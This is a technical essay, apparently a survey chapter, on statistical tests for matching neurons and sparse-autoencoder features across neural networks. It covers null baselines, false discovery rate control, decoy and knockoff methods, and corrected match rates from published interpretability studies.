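Scoring pairs on new documents also leaves shared causes of similarity in place. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, Kriegeskorte points out that two datasets should never be independent in every respect, because then no true effect would appear in both. The noise should differ between them, but confounds such as topic and position in the text recur along with true effects.

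When de Varda and colleagues compared hidden states, for example, randomly rotated axes scored almost as high as the original ones even on held-out sentences. Researchers therefore still need a baseline for shared structure, and they should compute it with the same split, searching among the rotated units on the first part of the data and scoring the best matches on the second.

The joint paper adds that a claim about people in general requires data from new people, not just new scans of the same people. By analogy, testing on new text can confirm that two particular networks share a unit, but a claim about all networks of that kind requires training new networks.

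### Pairing by activations and scoring by weights

Another way to avoid reusing noise is to score pairs with a different kind of measurement. Lan and colleagues paired SAE features by their activations and then compared the features' decoder vectors. Their main experiments compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, using dictionaries of 32,768 features, and Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 16,384. They recorded activations on 30,000 tokens of web text for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma.

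Lan and colleagues paired each feature with the feature in the other model that had the highest activation correlation with it. They then removed features whose five strongest activations included punctuation, spaces, line breaks or markers for the start or end of a text. They kept only pairs in which the two features shared at least one token among their five strongest activations. Finally, they removed pairs with correlations below 0.1 and, in the main results, matches in which several features had the same partner. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, this left 4,796 pairs, or 15% of a dictionary.

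They compared the decoder vectors with two scores that do not require the models to share coordinates. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of vectors to its main directions, finds the weighted sums of those directions that correlate most strongly across the pairs, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two features within each dictionary, then measures how strongly the distances in one dictionary correlate with those in the other.

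Lan and colleagues computed a p-value by randomly re-pairing the same selected features and recalculating the score. The p-value was at most 0.01 for nearly all pairs of layers, excluding the first layer of each model. They also tested groups of features related to one concept. The table gives the SVCCA scores for layers 3 and 5 of the two Pythia models and for layers 12 and 14 of the two Gemma models.

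| Concept | Pythia, matched pairs | Pythia, random pairs | Gemma, matched pairs | Gemma, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All these scores were significant at the 5% level except the one for countries in Gemma (p = 0.07), which was based on only 21 pairs. Random pairs mostly scored higher in smaller groups, from 0.05 for 228 pairs to 0.15 for 24, so raw scores for groups of different sizes are not directly comparable.

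Using decoder vectors as a second measure is a strength because they were fixed before Lan and colleagues collected the 30,000 tokens, so a coincidence in those tokens can't change them. If the pairs were arbitrary, their decoder vectors would correspond no better than those of random pairs. The results therefore show that activation-based pairing carries information about how the features are arranged in each model.

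But the random pairings do not repeat the search for the most correlated partner or the filters that follow it, so they can't be used to estimate how high the activation correlations would be by chance, or how many of the 4,796 pairs are real counterparts. The minimum correlation of 0.1 does little to exclude chance matches. The Pythia sample consists of 100 passages of at most 300 tokens. For a feature whose activation depends only on the passage, that amounts to 100 observations, and the best of 32,768 unrelated candidates would reach a correlation of about 0.4 by chance.

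Pairs can also beat random pairing without being the same feature. Two features that fire on the word "Paris" may each have a decoder vector that points towards its own model's typical activation for that word. If the two models arrange words similarly, SVCCA will be high for many such pairs, even if one feature represents cities and the other represents France. The filter for shared top tokens makes such pairs more likely. A stricter null would re-pair documents at random, repeat the search and all the filters, and compute SVCCA. To account for words that both models process, a researcher could also replace one dictionary with random features and run the same procedure.

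A second test for the concept groups comes closer to repeating the search. Lan and colleagues drew random feature subsets of the same size as the concept groups from both dictionaries and paired the features within them by activation correlation. The concept groups scored higher for every concept and layer. The test is easy to pass, however, because random subsets contain few counterparts. Even if every feature had one counterpart in the other dictionary, two random subsets of 228 features would contain only about 1.6 counterpart pairs on average. For future work, Lan and colleagues suggest a harder comparison that draws the random subsets from pairs that already correlate well across the whole dictionaries.

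Other checks suggest that sampling noise was not the main source of the scores. Results were similar with text from a different collection and, in all but one layer, with 90,000 tokens instead of 30,000. The filters had a larger effect. Removing shared partners raised SVCCA between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m from 0.03 to 0.35. In a separate test on two SAEs for a small story-writing model, removing features for periods and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens made no difference. The high scores therefore apply to the features that passed the filters rather than to whole dictionaries.

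### Testing matches by their effects

Li also tested matches on data that played no part in choosing them. The test checks whether removing a feature from an image encoder has nearly the same effect as removing its match. Li chose the matches by decoder cosine, which requires no images, and ran the test on images the SAEs had not trained on, so noise in the test images could not have influenced which pairs Li chose.

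Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings on one set of 500 images, then on another 500. The table also gives the number of strong matches, which are pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines are both above 0.7.

| Setting | Strong matches | Passed on first images | Passed on second images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 | 316 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 1,045 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 2,016 | 1,790 | 1,783 |

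The counts barely changed on the second set, as expected when the images are not used for matching. On the first set, every pair that passed was a strong match, but 41% of the strong matches in DINOv2's layer 6 failed. In these settings, a pair therefore had to meet the cosine threshold of 0.7 to pass, but meeting it was not enough.

When Li randomly reassigned the matches among the sampled features, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Like the random pairings of Lan and colleagues, this control does not repeat the search for best matches. Li did repeat the search for SAEs with frozen random decoders, and their pass rate was also zero.

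Another check shows that decoder vectors alone can mislead. Li copied each SAE, keeping the decoder vectors but shuffling the encoder vectors among the features. Every original feature then had a match in the copy with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but the matched features fired on different parts of the images, and none of 640 pairs passed.

Comparing what the two features add at the layer itself avoids this problem and takes less computation than running the rest of the encoder. The relative squared difference between their contributions is

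$$1 + q^2 - 2qc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the features' activations, and $q$ is the size of the second feature's activations divided by that of the first. The difference is small only if all three are close to 1. Predicting a pass when it was at most 0.25 gave the wrong answer for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines.

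Li added this rule after seeing the first results, so its advantage could have been circular. To check, Li tested it on the second set of images and on a new sample of features, and it again made fewer errors than the cosine rule. Li also looked for pairs the new rule consistently got wrong. Eight were wrong in the same direction in both halves of both image sets, but only one of them was still wrong in that direction on a third set.

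## When may thousands of matches be declared real?

Measuring each pair's similarity on fresh data gives a fair score, but researchers still have to decide which pairs to accept. They need to know whether a match is better than chance and whether it is strong enough to call the two units the same.

With enough text, nearly every best match is better than chance. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, warns that in a large sample a very low p-value can accompany a very small effect. Across 100 million independent tokens, for example, a correlation of 0.01 is far above chance but accounts for only one ten-thousandth of a unit's variance.

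Beating chance also doesn't establish what a unit does. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled each SAE feature in two Pythia models with the next token most over-represented where the feature fired. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as common there as elsewhere, and all 16 artificial null features failed. The researchers then removed the 150 most enriched features from each of four layers, one at a time, on separate text. Among those they could evaluate, 45% affected the prediction of their labelled token significantly more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The labels were therefore informative, but more than half of the evaluated features had no causal support, perhaps partly because the removal test missed some effects.

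### Two layers of multiple testing

Repeating the whole search in every shuffle accounts for the thousands of candidates each unit has. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used such a test to find the SAE feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of prompts. The largest difference was 31.55. The researchers then randomly relabelled the prompts 200 times, each time taking the largest difference over all features. These maxima averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55.

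A matching study repeats this test for every unit. If a dictionary has 24,576 features and none has a counterpart, about 1,229 of them will have a p-value of 0.05 or less. The null distribution of the maximum doesn't prevent this, because it corrects only for the candidates within each search, so researchers need another rule for the whole list of p-values.

### Limiting the share of false matches

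The most common rule is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false matches among those declared real.

1. Compute a p-value for each of the $m$ units from the null distribution of its best match, and sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Choose the highest tolerable FDR, $q$, and compare the $i$-th lowest p-value with $iq/m$.
3. Find the largest $i$ for which the p-value is at or below this limit.
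4. Accept that unit and every unit with a lower p-value.

An exercise in Hemerik's text has five p-values: 0.015, 0.025, 0.030, 0.200 and 0.720. With $q = 0.05$, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The two lowest p-values are above their limits, but the third equals its limit, so the procedure accepts all three. The stricter Bonferroni rule, which compares every p-value with $0.05/5 = 0.01$, accepts none.

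The limits follow from counting how many units would pass by luck. If the procedure accepts $R$ units with p-values up to $Rq/m$, then even if all $m$ units were unrelated, only about $m \times Rq/m = Rq$ would pass by luck, which is a share $q$ of those accepted. When some units have real matches, fewer can pass by luck, and the FDR is at most $q$ times the share of unrelated units.

This guarantee holds for independent p-values and for a form of positive dependence. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) explains that under this form, a low p-value for one unrelated unit must not make low p-values for other units less likely. Near-copies within a network meet this condition because they pass or fail together. One-to-one assignment may not, because a good partner assigned to one unit by chance is no longer available to the others. *Multiple testing under negative dependence*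 (2022) proves a separate bound for this kind of dependence.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction works under any dependence. It divides $q$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is about 10.7 for 24,576 units, so a limit of 5% becomes 0.47%. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes the resulting loss of power as substantial. For matches far above chance, the main drawback is that the correction requires about ten times as many shuffles.

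The FDR is an average over hypothetical repetitions of a study, so the share of false matches in any one study may be higher. If the FDR is 5%, the probability that at least half of the declared matches are false can be as high as 10%. Strong dependence makes this more likely, because groups of near-copies can pass by chance together.

### Avoiding even one false match

Some claims need a stricter guarantee, such as the claim that every accepted match is real. The familywise error rate is the probability of declaring at least one false match. The maximum-statistic method of Westfall and Young limits this rate by taking a second maximum, over all units.

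1. Shuffle the inputs of network B, using the same shuffle for every unit.
2. Find every unit's best match again, and record the highest similarity in the whole matrix.
3. Repeat this many times, and take the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima as the threshold.
4. Accept every unit whose real best match exceeds the threshold.
5. Remove the accepted units, recompute the threshold from the rest, and continue until no more units pass.

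The method keeps the dependence between units intact, so the threshold falls when many units are near-copies. In Hemerik's example with 4,088 tests, the method made 74 discoveries, compared with 53 for Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni. The guarantee holds if shuffling does not change the joint distribution of network B and all the truly unmatched units in network A. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) shows that when dependence stays within limited blocks, the threshold approaches the one a researcher would choose if they knew the true distribution.

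For well-behaved activations, even this strict threshold is low. For two dictionaries of 24,576 features each, it would be about 0.0064 with a million independent tokens. If every feature were constant within each of 1,000 documents, it would be about 0.20. A cut-off of 0.5 is far higher than needed to rule out chance in either case, so it has to be justified by how similar two units must be to count as the same.

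However, rare features can make the method useless. Suppose 1,000 features in each dictionary fire exactly once in a million tokens. In about 63% of shuffles, at least one pair fires on the same token and has a correlation of 1. The threshold is then 1, which no match can exceed, even between common, well-matched features. Researchers can avoid this by requiring a minimum number of firings, or by testing groups of features with similar firing rates separately. With ten groups, each would get an error rate of 0.5% to keep the total at 5%.

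### How many shuffles does this take?

With $K$ shuffles, the lowest possible permutation p-value is $1/(K+1)$. To declare a single match among 24,576 units at an FDR of 5%, Benjamini–Hochberg requires a p-value of $0.05/24{,}576$, or about two in a million. That takes almost half a million shuffles. If $R$ units beat all their shuffles, they share the lowest p-value and the limit is $R$ times higher:

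$$K+1 \ge \frac{m}{qR}$$

| Units that beat every shuffle | p-value required | Shuffles required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 491,519 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 4,915 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 491 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 49 |

If each search took ten seconds, half a million shuffles would take eight weeks, but 49 would take about eight minutes. Using only 49 shuffles is safe when there are thousands of real matches. Suppose 10,000 units have strong counterparts and the other 14,576 have none. Each unrelated unit has a 1 in 50 chance of a best match that scores higher than in all 49 shuffles, so about 292 of them pass by chance. The procedure then accepts roughly 10,292 matches, of which 2.8% are false.

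The Westfall–Young method works better for a single discovery, because it compares all units with one threshold. At the 5% level it needs at least 19 shuffles, although a few hundred give a more stable threshold.

### Estimating the null from the matches themselves

Another approach is to estimate the null distribution from the real scores. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) describes the statistician Bradley Efron's version of this, the empirical null. Efron converts each p-value to a z-score, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with that probability. If the theoretical null is right, the z-scores of unrelated units have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Efron estimates the mean and standard deviation from the central bulk of the z-scores instead of assuming these values. In a dataset on HIV, the fitted standard deviation was 0.75.

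An error in the standard deviation of the z-scores matters most in the tails. If 24,576 unrelated units had z-scores with a standard deviation of 1, on average fewer than one would exceed 4. An overlooked dependence between tokens that raised the standard deviation to 1.5 would increase that number to about 94.

The fitted null also gives each match its own probability of being false, called the local false discovery rate:

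$$\mathrm{fdr}(z) = \frac{\pi_0 f_0(z)}{f(z)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the share of unrelated units, $f_0$ is the density of their z-scores and $f$ is the density of all z-scores. The calculation needs at least hundreds of units, but they need not be independent. In *Rejoinder*, Efron (2008) explains that false discovery rates (FDRs) are ratios of expectations, so correlation biases them relatively little. *Testing the disjunction hypothesis using Voronoi diagrams with applications to genetics* (2013) reports that the empirical null controls the FDR under positive correlation but loses power when the tests are independent.

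Efron's method estimates the null from the bulk of the scores, so it assumes that most units are unrelated. It could suit the neurons of GPT-2, where only a few percent counted as universal. But more than half of the features of Pythia and Mamba had best matches above 0.7, so the fit would wrongly treat ordinary shared features as unrelated. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that even a seemingly negligible error in the fitted null can change the results considerably.

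### Counting false matches with decoys

Protein researchers have a similar search problem. A mass spectrometer breaks up peptides, which are short pieces of proteins, and records a spectrum of the fragments' masses. Software compares each spectrum with a database of peptides and keeps the best match, even if the database lacks the true peptide. *Current challenges in software solutions for mass spectrometry-based quantitative proteomics* credits Moore and colleagues with the idea of estimating how many of these matches are false by using decoys, which are artificial sequences usually made by reversing or shuffling real ones. Laboratories typically accept a false discovery rate (FDR) of 1% to 5%.

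To apply this to dictionary features, a researcher builds a false dictionary the same size as the real one and searches it with the same rule and threshold. The researcher then estimates the FDR by dividing the number of features that have a match in the false dictionary by the number that have one in the real dictionary. For example, if 14,000 of 24,576 features have a match in the real dictionary and 250 have one in the false dictionary, the estimated FDR is $250/14{,}000$, or about 1.8%.

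This estimate is cautious because the 250 comes from a search in which all 24,576 features lacked a counterpart. In the real search, most of the 14,000 features that passed do have one, which leaves only about 10,700 that could pass by chance. At the same rate, about 109 of them would pass, so the FDR would be closer to 0.8%.

A single decoy search can replace half a million shuffles because it counts false matches over all units instead of testing each unit separately. However, the estimate describes only the whole list. Suppose rare features account for 200 of the 250 decoy matches but only 1,000 of the 14,000 real ones. The estimated FDR is then 20% for rare features and 0.4% for the others, so researchers should count decoy matches separately by firing rate. The count also varies between decoys. Its standard deviation is about 16 if the features pass independently, but about 50 if they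 come in groups of ten near-copies. Averaging over several decoy dictionaries reduces this variation.

In another version, called target–decoy competition, real and decoy candidates compete in a single search. *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion* (2020) explains that if an incorrect match is equally likely to be real or a decoy, the number of decoys that win estimates the number of false matches among the real winners. The estimate is

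$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDR}} = \frac{1 + \text{decoy wins}}{\text{real wins}}$$

*A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2015) proved that the usual formula estimates the FDR conservatively but doesn't strictly control it, and that a slight modification does. The added 1 above provides this control. It also means that at an FDR of 5%, a researcher needs at least 20 real wins to declare any matches.

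He et al. found that the error rate could be controlled for distinct peptides but was difficult to control for individual spectra. Several spectra can come from the same peptide, so their errors are not independent. Near-copies of a unit within one network cause the same problem.

The result depends heavily on the choice of decoy. *Challenging targets or describing mismatches?* (2022) distinguishes decoys that describe what false matches look like from decoys that compete with real candidates. A dictionary of random directions serves neither purpose well if trained features cluster in the directions a layer uses most. The random directions would score below unrelated trained features too often, so the estimated FDR would be too low. A random SAE with matched sparsity, or real activations with whole documents swapped, would usually make a better decoy.

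*False discovery rates in spectral identification* (Jeong, Kim and Bandeira, 2012) found little consensus on how to use decoys without bias, even in protein research, where they are routine. *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* notes that many programs train a classifier to re-rank the matches, which can undermine error control. Adjusting filters until few decoys pass creates a similar problem, so the final error estimate then needs fresh decoys.

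### Knockoffs for SAE features

Knockoffs are artificial variables that are compared with the real variables in a prediction problem. A knockoff copies a variable's correlations with all the other variables but carries no extra information about the outcome. If a variable is no more useful for the prediction than its knockoff, the method rejects it.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to layer 3 of Pythia-70M. From 32,768 SAE features, Enkhbayar took the 512 with the highest average activation and used them, together with 512 knockoffs, to predict whether 4,096 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The score for feature $j$ was

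$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight in the prediction and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its knockoff's weight. At a target FDR of 10%, the method selected the 129 features with a score of at least 0.158. The rule has the same form as the decoy formula. It adds 1 to the number of features with a score of −0.158 or lower and divides by 129, so at most 11 knockoffs can have beaten their features by that margin.

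Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information about the task and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a feature for French text or for commas may be real without helping to predict sentiment. The procedure controls errors for one task in one model, not for matches between models. It tests whether a feature helps when all the others are available, so two near-copies may both fail the test.

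The guarantee also requires knowing the joint distribution of the features, which Hemerik calls a big assumption. Enkhbayar substituted a normal distribution. SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero, so normally distributed knockoffs are easy to tell apart from them. The actual FDR could therefore differ from 10%.

### What do cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 mean?

Almost no unrelated pair reaches 0.5 in a wide layer or over a long text, so the usual cut-offs mainly define what counts as the same unit. The table shows how loose these cut-offs are, assuming that two features have identical activations up to scale and differ only in direction. The middle column gives the smallest possible squared error when one feature's contribution to the layer replaces the other's, as a share of the original contribution. This error is $1-c^2$, where $c$ is the decoder cosine.

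| Decoder cosine | Smallest replacement error | Lowest possible cosine between two features that both match a third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | −0.50 |
| 0.70 | 51% | −0.02 |
| 0.87 | 24% | 0.51 |
| 0.96 | 8% | 0.84 |

At a cosine of 0.7, replacing a feature with its match gets about half of the contribution wrong even under ideal conditions. Features A and C can also both match feature B at 0.7 while being at right angles to each other, as the last column shows. To guarantee that A and C match each other at 0.7, each would have to match B at 0.92 or higher. The last column also applies to activation correlations.

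Li's removal tests support a stricter cut-off for claims about what features do. The cut-offs that best predicted success on a separate set of 2,560 pairs were a decoder cosine of 0.96 and an encoder cosine of 0.71. If later layers exactly preserved the squared difference between two features' contributions, no pair with a decoder cosine below 0.87 could stay within Li's limit of 25%. This helps to explain why many matches above 0.7 failed.

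A cut-off of 0.5 is weaker still. Nearly all features passed it in *Features of SAEs are universal*, even though one run's SAE failed on another run's activations. Excess correlation is a difference between two correlations, so 0.5 means something different there, and two studies that both use 0.5 aren't necessarily comparable.

Two match rates with the same cut-off of 0.7 can also differ widely. In Pythia-70M, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* found that fewer than 10% of live features had a decoder match above 0.7, and fewer than 2% met the stricter rule of Paulo and Belrose. Penalizing large weights during training raised these shares to about 50% and 35%. But in the SAEs with 40 active features per token, the penalty also reduced the live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of features meeting the stricter rule therefore perhaps doubled, from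 at most 330 to about 600, although the match rate under that rule rose more than tenfold.

If many scores lie near the cut-off, a study should report the number of matches at several cut-offs, with the estimated false discovery rate for each. A low cut-off may be enough for finding pairs to inspect by hand, but claiming that two features are interchangeable requires a high cut-off and a test of their effects.

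### How often does a feature reappear?

Gerasimov and colleagues replace the verdict from a single comparison with a probability. They take one SAE as the anchor and search for each of its features in $N$ other SAEs trained from different seeds. If feature $i$ has a match above the 0.7 cut-off in $X_i$ of them, its estimated probability of reappearing is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{N}$$

In their main experiment, on layer 7 of GPT-2, each SAE had 16,384 features and $N$ was 95. So a feature counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 91 of the other SAEs, and as unstable if it reappeared in at most 4.

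On average, a feature had a probability of about 0.75 of reappearing. Comparing two SAEs would give roughly the same match rate, but couldn't show whether every feature had a 75% chance of reappearing or three quarters of them always did. The distribution of probabilities had peaks near both ends, so the features differ greatly. The paper reports 45% of features as stable and 8% as unstable in one table, but 52% and 10% in another for what appears to be the same setting, so the exact shares are uncertain. In both tables, at least 38% of features were neither stable nor unstable.

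The shares also varied with the model, layer and dictionary size.

| Model and layer | Features | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 16,384 | 34% | 22% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 16,384 | 48% | 3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 16,384 | 51% | 6% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 65,536 | 32% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 16,384 | 68% | 0.5% |

Requiring a feature to match across many SAEs rules out most chance matches. Even if an unrelated feature had a 50% chance of a false match in each SAE, it would almost never match in 91 out of 95. But repetition doesn't rule out matches due to causes that all the runs share. Gerasimov and colleagues trained every SAE on the same activations in the same order, so $\hat p_i$ measures how consistently a feature reappears from a new starting point, not whether it would reappear with new data or a new model.

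Untrained models help check whether matches are real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of cut-offs. Training on the same tokens was therefore not enough to make the SAEs learn the same directions. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still receive high scores.

In the trained model, the descriptions of stable and unstable features differ. Among features with reliable descriptions, 39% of the descriptions of unstable features mentioned a substring, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, compared with 11% for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. In the comparison of Pythia and Mamba, by contrast, the closest matches were mostly single-token features. The two studies used different measures and compared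 different things, so the most reproducible features within one model need not be those with the highest correlations between models.

The probability still depends on the cut-off of 0.7. Raising the cut-off lowered the stable share and raised the unstable share for every type of SAE, but did not change how the types ranked. Comparisons between training methods are therefore safer than claims about how many features are reproducible.

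Ten extra SAEs would identify many of the intermediate features. A feature with a 0.5 probability of appearing in each SAE has only about a 1 in 500 chance of appearing in all ten or in none. Identifying features near the top of the intermediate range would take more runs, since one with a probability of 0.9 still has a 35% chance of appearing in all ten.

Researchers can also compare every pair of SAEs, but the pairs are not independent. Ninety-six SAEs form 4,560 pairs, and one unusual SAE affects 95 of them. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore treats scores from pairs of seeds as dependent and compares each score with its own random-dictionary baseline. Error bars calculated as if the 4,560 pairs were independent would be too narrow.

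## How much of the reported match rates survives correction?

Luck alone explains very little of the match rates reported for large language models. Baselines that keep some of the structure two networks share remove more, and in a few cases they remove almost everything. To compare the corrections, we can apply the calibration of Gröger and colleagues to every study that gives enough detail:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{observed}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

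Wang and colleagues reported an average of 0.681 for Pythia and Mamba, which falls to 0.60 after correcting for their floor of 0.196. Three well-known studies gave no chance level for their matches, so we first have to estimate one where possible.

### Features and neurons in two one-layer models

Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer language models that differed only in their random seeds. They trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on each. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron.

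Sampling noise can't explain either figure. Over 10,000 independent tokens, the best match among 4,096 unrelated candidates would average only about 0.04. Features for single tokens are a more serious concern. Bricken and colleagues trained another dictionary on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights, to see how much of a dictionary reflects the text rather than the model. They found many single-token features and could make little sense of the others. They did not measure how well two such dictionaries match each other, which would have provided a baseline.

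The claim that features match better than neurons would hold for most chance levels. If the neurons had a chance level of 0.08, as in the Pythia–Mamba comparison, their corrected score would be 0.41. The features' corrected score would fall to 0.41 only if their chance level were about 0.52. Dictionaries full of single-token features might have a chance level that high, so it is still worth measuring.

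Bricken and colleagues also checked whether matched features have the same effects. In a one-layer model, each feature directly raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. Matched features often agreed poorly on these effects. For example, two features for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the vocabulary correlated at only 0.23. The researchers attribute most of the gap to tokens that were already implausible. When they multiplied each activation by the feature's effect on the actual next token, the resulting correlations agreed well with activation correlation. Part of that agreement is automatic, because both measures contain the activations.

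### Shared neurons in vision networks

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues searched for units that recur across three image generators and five networks that analyse images. They ran the analysing networks on 1,600 generated images and resized all activation maps to a common grid. They correlated units over all images and positions, and kept a pair if each unit was among the other's five best matches. Grouping similar units typically left about 50 concepts, from a person's hand to contours and shading.

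They argued that the mutual rule discards noisy matches, but they did not test the rule against a null. If the similarities were independent and random, with equal numbers of units on both sides, each unit would have an average of 3.8 mutual matches by chance.

Chance matches seem to be much rarer in real networks than they would be if similarities were independent. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, accepts only mutual best matches. Shuffling the inputs of one model left roughly 20 to 100 matches for each pair of models. Even the smallest models had about 40,000 neurons, so independent similarities would have produced 20,000 or more matches. This doesn't give a chance level for the 2023 study, which used a looser rule and different networks.

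Shared context is more likely than chance to inflate the match rates. Dravid and colleagues show an image of a dog whose tongue isn't visible, yet matched units in two networks respond where the tongue would normally be. Swapping activation maps between images of the same kind of object, while keeping positions fixed, would show how much of a match comes from location alone.

The matches carry useful information. When the researchers used them to help a generator reproduce 5,000 photographs, a standard measure of image quality rose from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. They didn't repeat the test with randomly paired units, which would have shown whether the improvement depends on the matching.

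### Consistency between training runs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely measure whether SAEs learn the same features in different training runs. Their score is the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder vectors under the best one-to-one assignment. They call it a mean correlation coefficient, but it does not involve activations.

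They compared seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations, scored highest in both models, at 0.818 and 0.790. Standard SAEs, which penalize total activation, scored lowest, at 0.474 and 0.572. Random dictionaries of the same sizes would score about 0.15 in Pythia and 0.09 in Gemma. Correcting for this chance level gives 0.79 and 0.77 for TopK, and 0.38 and 0.53 for standard SAEs.

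The exact chance level hardly affects the result for TopK SAEs, but it does affect the result for standard SAEs. If the features in Pythia were concentrated in the equivalent of 100 dimensions, the chance level would rise to about 0.40, and the corrected scores would be 0.70 for TopK SAEs and only 0.12 for standard SAEs.

Song and colleagues also asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the descriptions of matched TopK features were. Pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, while pairs above 0.58, about 83% of the total, averaged 8.3. Random directions would almost never reach a cosine of 0.34 here, so matched features can have different descriptions even when their similarity is far above chance.

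Chance matters more in their artificial data. They generated activations from 16 known directions in eight dimensions and measured how well SAEs recovered those directions. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and standard SAEs 0.63. But a random dictionary of 16 directions would score between about 0.58 and 0.68, so the standard SAEs may have recovered nothing. They ran the test to illustrate a theorem that sparse dictionaries are unique under certain conditions, including perfect reconstruction. SAEs for language models don't reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their features will recur.

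*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 100 true directions in 80 dimensions. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.572 against each other but 0.479 against the true directions. Correcting for a chance level of about 0.26 lowers these scores to 0.42 and 0.30. Some of the agreement between SAEs was on wrong directions, so consistency between runs does not show that the features are correct.

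### The results on a common scale

A dagger marks chance levels calculated from the formula for random directions.

| Study and units | Candidates | Tokens, inputs or dimensions | Score and pairing | Null | Raw result | Chance level | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rosetta Neurons*, vision units | | 1,600 images | Correlation, mutual five best | None | About 50 concepts | | |
| Bricken and colleagues, SAE features | 4,096 | | Correlation, best match | None | 0.72 (median) | | |
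| Bricken and colleagues, neurons | 512 | | Correlation, best match | None | 0.46 (median) | | |
| Gurnee and colleagues, GPT-2 medium neurons | 98,304 per model | 100 million tokens | Correlation, best match | Rotated layer | 1.27% with excess above 0.5 | Subtracted | |
| *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Pythia-160M neurons | 36,864 | About 10 million tokens | Correlation, mutual best match | Untrained models | 8.6% | 0.3% | 0.08 |
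| de Varda and colleagues, hidden-state units | | 627 sentences | Held-out correlation, best match | Rotated layer | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Wang and colleagues, Pythia and Mamba features | 589,824 | 1 million tokens | Correlation, best match | Random SAE | 0.681 | 0.196 | 0.60 |
| The same, two Pythia models | 294,912 | 1 million tokens | Correlation, best match | Random SAE | 0.725 | 0.196 | 0.66 |
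| The same, two sets of SAEs | 294,912 | 1 million tokens | Correlation, best match | Random SAE | 0.806 | 0.196 | 0.76 |
| The same, Pythia and Mamba neurons | | 1 million tokens | Correlation, best match | Random baseline | 0.291 | 0.078 | 0.23 |
| Liu, arithmetic model | | 128 dimensions | Decoder cosine, best match | Random dictionaries | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| *PhysSAE*, SAE features | 512 | 128 dimensions | Decoder cosine, one-to-one | Random dictionaries | 0.265–0.270 | 0.255 | 0.01–0.02 |
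| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 768 dimensions | Both cosines at least 0.7, one-to-one | None | 42% | Almost 0† | 0.42 |
| The same, Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 4,096 dimensions | Both cosines at least 0.7, one-to-one | None | 30% | Almost 0† | 0.30 |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M, TopK | 16,384 | 768 dimensions | Absolute decoder cosine, one-to-one | None | 0.818 | 0.15† | 0.79 |
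| The same, standard SAEs | 16,384 | 768 dimensions | Absolute decoder cosine, one-to-one | None | 0.474 | 0.15† | 0.38 |
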